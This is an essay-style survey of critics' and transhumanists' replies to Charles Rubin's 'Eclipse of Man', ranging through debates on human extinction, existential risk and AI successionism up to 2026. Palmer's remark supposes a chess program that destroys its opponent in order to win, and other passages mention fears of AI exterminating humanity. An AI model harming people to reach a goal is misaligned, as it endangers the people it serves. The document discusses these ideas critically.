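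Rubin's modesty covers more than Comfort's humility, because Rubin is worried about human vices as well as human ignorance. Better biology would not stop people from using a new power cruelly. Modesty and humility can also lead to different conclusions. If researchers learned to abolish grief and understood every effect of the procedure, Comfort's humility would give them no reason to stop, but Rubin could still ask whether people who never grieved would love one another as we do. If doctors wanted to cure an inherited disease by a method with unknown effects on the patient's descendants, their aim would be modest enough for Rubin, and Comfort would have the better reason to object.

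Rubin jokingly replied that a "federal humility commission" would sound just as silly. That is true, but it leaves open how far people should scale back. He explained that he had chosen the word "modesty" to stress that moral choices are inescapable, but this doesn't help a regulator decide which choice to make. Comfort's humility has no fixed limit either, though it does at least suggest what to look for, such as how long researchers have followed a treatment's effects and how well they can explain them.

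### Evolution or extinction

Palmer agreed with Rubin that doing things merely because we can is not progress. He also thought progress should benefit the whole species, not just a few people. But he compared the book's attitude to the future with that of a toddler who dips a toe in the water and runs away screaming. He also objected to the word "extinction". He argued that a species goes extinct when it disappears, whereas Rubin describes something closer to evolution. If some people left Earth and adapted to life elsewhere, the result would be "a sub dividing of the species".

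"Extinction" and "evolution" are not really opposites. A species can end by evolving into another one, which biologists call pseudoextinction because the line of descent continues. Rubin means something similar. In an extract from his introduction printed by The New Atlantis, he asks whether we want to look forward to "a future where man is absent", and in his sense man would be absent even if we had posthuman descendants. If machines replaced people, "evolution" would be only a metaphor. Still, Palmer has a point about tone. "Extinction" makes most readers think of mass death, and a gradual change in which every generation lived out its life would involve none. Anyone who agrees with Blitz that the important goods stay constant might even welcome such a change. Rubin needs the rest of his argument, not just the word "extinction", to show that it would be a loss.

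Palmer's example of a divided species raises a different problem for Rubin. If one branch changes and the other stays human, humanity has not gone extinct in any sense. Rubin predicts that competition would push unaltered humans aside, but this is less convincing if the two branches live on different planets.

Elsewhere Palmer treats the whole book as a forecast. He says that disembodied minds are possible but unlikely, because people have "a natural tie" to their humanity, and he accuses Rubin of blurring science fiction with fact. He suggests that real extinction would most likely come from something like a chess program that concludes it can be certain of winning only by physically destroying its opponent. None of this answers Rubin's main claim, which is about what transhumanists want. The New Atlantis's page for the book uses the phrase "ideology of human extinction", and people can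 hold an ideology even if they never achieve its aims. Rubin thought it "very likely" that the future would differ from the one transhumanists describe. If Palmer is right about our natural tie to humanity, that would help explain why the transhumanist project might fail, which Rubin would presumably welcome.

Palmer ends by arguing that because we are part of a changing universe, we must change with it and even relish doing so. This doesn't follow, since change can be harmful, as in an ice age. The argument resembles Reade's belief that nature has purposes and uses evil as "the raw material of good". But in Darwin's theory, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so evolutionary change isn't necessarily an improvement.

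Palmer's point about medicine is sounder, but Rubin had already accepted most of it. Palmer observes that surgeons mend limbs with metal plates and joints with titanium screws, and that tiny machines that attacked cancer cells or repaired nerves would do the same work on a smaller scale. Rubin (2009), in *Human Dignity and the Future of Man*, had likewise presented gene therapy and cell-repairing machines as what anyone would expect from medicine's past success. *Eclipse of Man* also allows for such treatments.

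Rubin worries about where a series of reasonable steps might lead. He writes that it is hard to see how we will avoid choices that "could provide building blocks for a project of human extinction". If Palmer is right that advanced nanomedicine is continuous with ordinary repair, there is no obvious place to stop between the titanium screw and the redesigned body. That makes each new treatment easier to accept and makes it harder for Rubin to say which one to refuse.

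## Transhumanist replies and the dispute over human extinction, 2010 to 2026

No prominent transhumanist seems to have reviewed *Eclipse of Man*. The most likely publishers of a review were the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank founded by Nick Bostrom and James Hughes, but none of them appears to have published one. The transhumanists who did answer Rubin were mostly responding to his shorter, earlier writing, such as a blog post, the 2003 essay on machine minds, or a single sentence from 2006.

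Bostrom had a chance to reply to Rubin before Eclipse of Man was published. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, published Bostrom's essay on dignity together with a response by Rubin, which The New Atlantis later reprinted. Rubin argued that Bostrom had taken his idea of dignity from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who would almost certainly have opposed the transhumanist programme. According to the Futurisms writers at The New Atlantis, Bostrom declined an offer to respond.

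### Munkittrick's demand for a positive case

In early 2010 Hughes was writing a series of essays for IEET on problems within transhumanism, and Futurisms was publishing a reply to each. He ended his essay on democracy and rule by experts with a list of democracy's recent failures, including American health care reform and the international climate negotiations. He added that he would be tempted by enlightened despotism too if he could convince himself that it was the only way forward. Rubin responded with a passage from Alexis de Tocqueville on the evils of despotism and suggested that transhumanists were drawn to a despot of their own.

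In *New Atlantis' Response to Hughes' Problems of Transhumanism*, Kyle Munkittrick (2010) accused Rubin of cherry-picking. He pointed out that Hughes had spent the essay looking for a justification of despotism and failed to find one. Munkittrick, a programme director at IEET, was defending a colleague, but he called the Futurisms blog "refreshing" because its writers did not treat transhumanists as lunatics or villains. Adam Keiper, the editor of The New Atlantis, had already defended Rubin by saying that readers expect an author's deepest conclusions in the last paragraph.

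Munkittrick was right about the sentence, because Hughes says only that he would be tempted *if* he could convince himself, which implies that he has not. Keiper could have made the narrower point that the sentence makes Hughes's loyalty to democracy depend on whether democracy works. But it would be unfair to rest much on one sentence when the same essay condemns despotism outright.

Munkittrick also complained more broadly that the Futurisms writers never followed their criticisms through. Rubin had quoted Tocqueville to show that despots are bad, which Hughes already believed, but had not explained why an artificial despot would be worse than a human one. Munkittrick could tell what the writers opposed but not what they valued, and he wrote, "Give me a why." He thought they had to judge transhumanists by transhumanists' own criteria because their own values were unclear.

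Keiper answered by email, and Munkittrick posted the answer under his article. Keiper said that the blog existed to monitor and criticise transhumanism, not to present a philosophy of its own. He compared its writers to "food critics who want to help you find a better restaurant" rather than chefs. This is a reasonable defence of a blog, because people can find a contradiction in someone else's position without having a position themselves. Rubin had done this in 2006 when he argued that compassion for disabled people presupposes the norm of health that transhumanists want to leave behind. But an opponent can remove a contradiction by giving up either of the conflicting claims. A transhumanist could stop appealing to a norm of health and say that more ability is better than less, and Rubin would then need values of his own to object.

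Munkittrick gave his own view as an example of what he wanted. He believed that natural rights emerge with mental capacities such as autonomy, sentience and empathy. He thought this explained why a single cell has fewer rights than a child and a child fewer than an adult, and it let him accept rights for non-human minds without changing his other beliefs. His view is clear, but it would have alarmed Rubin. If rights keep increasing with capacity, as the steps from cell to child to adult suggest, posthumans would have more rights than we do. They would be our equals if rights instead stopped increasing at a level of capacity that humans already reach.

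In the last chapter of *Eclipse of Man*, Rubin makes clear what he values, which meets part of Munkittrick's demand. But Munkittrick had also asked for reasons, and even the book's religious reviewers thought Rubin gave too few.

### A concession and a summary

Michael Anissimov, who wrote the transhumanist blog Accelerating Future, changed his opinion of Rubin's work. In November 2009 he had suggested that critics of transhumanism had religious motives and wanted the same immortality he did, but by magic. The New Atlantis' *Looking for serious debate* called his post lazy and dishonest, and said that nobody at Futurisms had ever argued from religion. In the comments, Anissimov answered more mildly, admitting that he had been complaining about religious bioethicists in general. He promised to read some of the journal's papers and asked whether its writers wanted to ban all enhancement or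 only regulate it carefully. He favoured some form of regulation himself. The Futurisms reply dealt with religion and did not answer his question.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, joined the same discussion and challenged Futurisms to name a single bioconservative paper that engaged with "advanced" transhumanist writing, in which he included his own. Futurisms named Rubin's 2008 chapter on Bostrom, Max More and David Pearce. Transhumanists seldom praised Rubin, but an unsigned comment then granted that the chapter "seems reasonably engaged".

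Anissimov's concession probably came after November 2009, because that month he said that nothing on the blog had yet stuck in his mind. The New Atlantis reported on Futurisms that he had described what he saw as a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking and credited an essay by Rubin with prompting him. Rubin's colleagues, who wrote the short report, were pleased to have set Anissimov "on the right path" but did not name the essay or explain the problem. They also quoted his complaint that it was "unacceptable" for rifle bullets to damage human tissue so badly, so he had clearly not given up on enhancement.

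One reader of that report read Rubin's essay and was unpersuaded. He thought it was aimed at a mass movement, but he expected many small communities, some transhumanist and some traditional, that would trade with one another and let people move between them. Radical transhumanists could leave for space. This is a better answer to Rubin than most, because it explains how people who refused enhancement might avoid competing with those who accepted it. But the reader assumed that change would be slow. He thought the software for artificial intelligence would take centuries, and AI has since advanced much faster. He also counted an IQ of about 300 as a "modest" increase, and traditional communities might not trade on equal terms for long with neighbours that intelligent.

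Two years after the book came out, the philosopher John Messerly gave IEET's readers a fair account of Rubin's 2003 essay in *Summary of Charles T. Rubin's "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature"* (2016). He called the essay a "systematic attack" on Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec but did not defend them, and he did not mention the book. His one-line version of Rubin's conclusion is that we should "accept our finitude", which sounds more resigned than Rubin is.

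The comparison with our primate ancestors in Messerly's summary helps Rubin less than it seems to. Those primates could not have imagined a good human life and would be uncomfortable in our world, so, the argument goes, we have no reason to think we could recognise a good posthuman life. But most people are glad that the primates had descendants unlike themselves. If the primates' inability to imagine our lives was no reason for them to stay as they were, our inability to imagine posthuman lives may not be a reason for us to do so. Rubin could reply that the primates did not choose to become human and so took no responsibility for the risk.

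A commenter called Rubin "Panglossian", after the Voltaire character who thinks this is the best of all possible worlds. The commenter thought the human condition was easier to praise from a rich country than when sick or poor. Because Rubin supports curing disease and reducing poverty, the objection applies only to suffering that nobody can relieve without altering human beings, and Rubin has said little about such cases.

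### Extinction as accident and extinction as goal

Researchers who study existential risk mostly treat human extinction as a disaster to prevent, while Rubin writes about people who would welcome it. The two subjects overlap because of how transhumanists defined existential risk. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with R.U. Sirius, the philosopher Émile Torres said that the term originally covered anything that might stop us from creating a posthuman civilisation. By that definition, it would be a catastrophe if humans survived for ever but never became posthuman, while their gradual replacement by posthumans might be a success. Rubin would call that replacement extinction, so the two sides could agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

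Some transhumanists have argued that replacing humans with posthumans is safer than not doing so. First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* quotes one who concedes that creating posthumans may be a very dangerous experiment but thinks it more dangerous not to try, since technology makes it likely that a "human-only future" will end in extinction. The magazine retorted that apparently the only way to save humanity is to get rid of it ourselves. This does not answer the argument, which is about whether anyone will be left. Someone who cares about intelligence, love or knowledge, rather than human beings specifically, could reasonably prefer posthumans to an empty planet. The argument is weak in its prediction that posthumans would be safer. New powers might make extinction more likely, but it is hard to see why beings with still greater powers would be less likely to misuse them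 unless they were also wiser.

In his 2008 chapter, Rubin had criticised the usual transhumanist policy on such risks. Bostrom's FAQ admitted that we would create the gravest dangers ourselves, and recommended using advanced technology to guard against them. Genetic engineers might create a weaponised disease, for example, but it would also take genetic engineers to find the cure. Anyone who held back would be at the mercy of those who did not. Rubin thought this argument powerful but incomplete, because it shows only that restraint is difficult, not that it is impossible. Governments have not fully stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, yet hardly anyone wants to publish the plans and sell the materials freely. Even Kurzweil had joined Bill Joy, a prominent critic, in protesting against the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

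### Rubin on Kirsch

In 2023 the poet and critic Adam Kirsch published *The Revolt Against Humanity*, a short book about two groups who expect humanity to end and in some sense approve. The groups are radical environmentalists, whom he calls "Anthropocene antihumanists" after the proposed name for a geological age of human influence, and transhumanists. Rubin reviewed the book in *The New Atlantis* under the title "Humanity Does Not Strike Back" and observed that the pairing was not new. In *The Green Crusade* (1994) he had called the robots' world and the world of Sasquatch "two sides of the same coin". He took the Sasquatch reference from Bill Devall, a radical environmentalist who had wondered whether the legendary ape-man might stand for a more mature kind of human being.

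Rubin thought that Kirsch described both groups fairly and then surrendered to them. Kirsch argued that humanists could not set an arbitrary limit to progress without betraying their own commitment to freedom and reason, and he admired the extinctionists for being willing to sacrifice themselves. He ended by hoping that "we" would not have the bad luck to belong to the last generation. Rubin called this irresponsible, because Kirsch was hoping that somebody else would live with the consequences of ideas he had helped to spread. Rubin took this sense of responsibility from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people have a duty to see that humanity continues.

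In the review, Rubin makes more of a positive case than he had in his replies to Munkittrick or Comfort. He argues that people can find meaning in their mortality because each is a link in a chain of generations. Immanuel Kant had noticed that progress requires people to work for ends they will not live to enjoy, which would be tragic if their descendants did not benefit. If we made extinction a goal, there would be no such descendants. Someone would still have to maintain roads and institutions until the end, but it would be hard to say why anyone should bother or have children. If environmentalists achieved a flourishing planet without people, nobody would be left to appreciate it or to deflect the next large asteroid.

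This is a strong argument against wanting humanity to die out and leave nothing behind, but a much weaker one against transhumanism. Parents who expected their line to lead to posthumans would still have descendants to work for, and those descendants could deflect asteroids. To extend the argument to transhumanism, Rubin has to add that superintelligent successors would be incomprehensible to us. He disputed this point with Mark Blitz, who thought we could understand at least some of what would be good for them.

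Rubin also noticed a difference that counts against pairing the two groups. He thought it a "stretch" to credit transhumanists with self-sacrifice, since Kurzweil promises immortality and unheard-of sexual pleasure. Both groups may foresee a world without humans as we know them, but transhumanists want to live for ever, while the other group wants to stop having children.

### Ćirković on false symmetry

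Milan Ćirković, the Belgrade astronomer who had linked SETI with transhumanism in 2003, took up that difference in a paper for the Journal of Posthuman Studies. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) reviews Kirsch together with the science journalist Adam Becker, whose *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks Silicon Valley's plans for the future. Ćirković treats Kirsch as a sincere investigator who went wrong and Becker as a propagandist. He argues that Becker is wrong to attack people who study existential risk, because no future is possible unless someone manages such risks.

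Ćirković's main targets are Kirsch and Becker, but he also answers Rubin by name, and his is the fullest transhumanist reply to Rubin. It appeared twelve years after *Eclipse of Man* but responds to Rubin's 2006 essay in *The New Atlantis*. Ćirković gives the name "Rubin's fallacy" to the essay's last sentence, in which Rubin writes that the party of post-humanity "gives up on mankind, which it barely understands". Ćirković cites the book only in a footnote, as evidence that Rubin knows his science.

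Ćirković first objects that new forms of life need not replace old ones. Bacteria and other simple cells did not die out when complex cells evolved about two billion years ago, and mammals have not eliminated lizards or birds. Posthumans could likewise live alongside human beings. He also says that most living transhumanists do not regard the extinction of ordinary humans as necessary or desirable, though he offers no survey to support this.

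The biology is correct, but Ćirković chose examples that favor his argument. Bacteria survived because they live in ways that complex cells do not, while Neanderthals, who lived much as our ancestors did, died out. Rubin fears beings who would compete with us for jobs, land and status, so the Neanderthals are the closer precedent. Also, when Rubin wrote of giving up on mankind, he meant an attitude. Evolution has no attitude to bacteria, whereas Moravec and others have said in print what they hope will happen to us.

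Ćirković then asks what it means to say that transhumanists barely understand mankind, and whether they read less Shakespeare or go to the theatre less than conservatives do. He suspects that Rubin would let cultural conservatives speak for humanity, which would be parochial even within the West. Who speaks for humanity is a good question, and Comfort had raised a version of it when he noticed how few kinds of people appear in Rubin's book.

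Rubin's 2006 essay does explain what he meant, which had nothing to do with reading lists. One of the books he reviewed was a memoir by Michael Chorost, who lost his remaining hearing at 36 and received a cochlear implant, a device that sends sound signals directly to the auditory nerve. When a woman he liked turned him down, Chorost was proud that he did not get angry or try to make her feel guilty. He wondered whether, as a cyborg, he was so new that the species did not know what to do with him. Rubin thought that Chorost was just learning to behave like a gentleman, and that the talk of cyborgs kept him from seeing it. This is a perceptive reading of Chorost, but it is too little evidence to condemn a whole movement, especially since Chorost also gave the ordinary explanation himself when he wrote that a past relationship had taught him that nobody can demand love.

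Ćirković has the stronger argument about the supposed symmetry. He compares the three positions to a triangle in which humanism and transhumanism are close together and antihumanism is far from both. He points out that extinction prevents all further choices, whereas a transhumanist future might keep human values even if it did not keep human bodies. He quotes with approval Rubin's remark that making extinction a goal would render our work absurd, but adds the condition that "disappear" must mean vanishing without trace, not turning into something better that preserves what we value. Rubin would reject this condition because he doubts that the values would survive the change.

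Ćirković is less convincing about artificial intelligence. To calm fears that AI will exterminate us, he quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who calls future AIs our descendants and says that natural selection does not approve of favouring our own generation over later ones. But natural selection only describes which genes spread, and an AI carries none of ours. Nor do we have a duty to spread our genes, since people who use contraception do nothing wrong. Ćirković lists a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an example of the fears he wants to calm. Yudkowsky, who in 2009 presented his own work as advanced transhumanism, is now among the best-known people trying to prevent human extinction. His case supports Ćirković's claim that transhumanists need not want us gone, but not his confidence that we have little to fear from AI.

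### AI successionism

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its supporters are closer to Rubin's description of extinctionists than most transhumanists are. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel described a gathering of successionists at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, wanted to discuss what would make an AI a "worthy successor". He compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether we should pass the flame on if AI could carry it further. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he did not mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

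Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Samuel concludes that the view is not a fringe one. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, went there to say that AI should remain a tool. The guests who agreed with Faggella also wanted different things. Some hoped to merge with machines, and some did not care whether anything human remained. Ćirković says that most transhumanists do not want humans to disappear, but this is less reassuring if a minority who do, or who do not mind, are helping to build the machines.

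Torres (2025) had reached a similar diagnosis a year earlier. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* begins with an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated before agreeing that the human race should survive. Thiel wants to keep his body but transform it. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the more radical wish to do without biology, by uploading human minds to computers or building separate AIs to replace us. The article cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he often meets AI workers who think the world would be better without people, and that some of these workers consider it unethical to have children.

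Like Rubin in 2003, Torres doubts that a person would survive being uploaded. A computer could run two copies of an uploaded mind. If both were you, and one died while the other lived, you would be dead and alive at once. Torres concludes that selves cannot be duplicated and so cannot be uploaded. The example shows that two copies cannot both be you, but it does not rule out that a single copy could be. Still, anyone considering the procedure would want to know why making a second copy should matter so much.

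Torres and Rubin differ about what is wrong with the people they describe. Torres, whose article belongs to a series on technology and democratic crisis, sees the danger as domination: earlier eugenicists wanted some groups to rule over others, and these people want a new species to rule over everyone. Samuel likewise stresses the successionists' money and their links to the authoritarian right. Rubin, a conservative, thinks transhumanists have lost any idea of what is worth choosing. He also warned in 2006 about what enhanced people might do to the rest, so the concerns overlap, but there is no sign that Samuel or Torres took theirs from him, and critics of any politics could read the successionists' openly stated aims for themselves.

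Samuel answers them that value is always value *to someone*, and that humans are valuable to humans. This gives people a reason to resist replacement, but it would give AIs an equally good reason to prefer AIs. Samuel also rejects the defence of humanity closest to Rubin's. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo urges people to "remain profoundly human". Samuel thinks this is not enough, because human beings have always been changing themselves. Farmed food reshaped our jaws, for example, and algorithms are reshaping our attention. Samuel wants a new humanism that helps people decide which changes to accept, something readers had been asking Rubin for since 2010.

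AI companies have begun to distinguish publicly between augmenting people and replacing them. In May 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, interprets this as an attempt to reassure people worried about their jobs. Altman had earlier signed up with a company that proposed to preserve his brain for uploading. He may see no conflict between that plan and his statement, since he would consider the upload to be himself, but Rubin would say that enough augmentation amounts to replacement.
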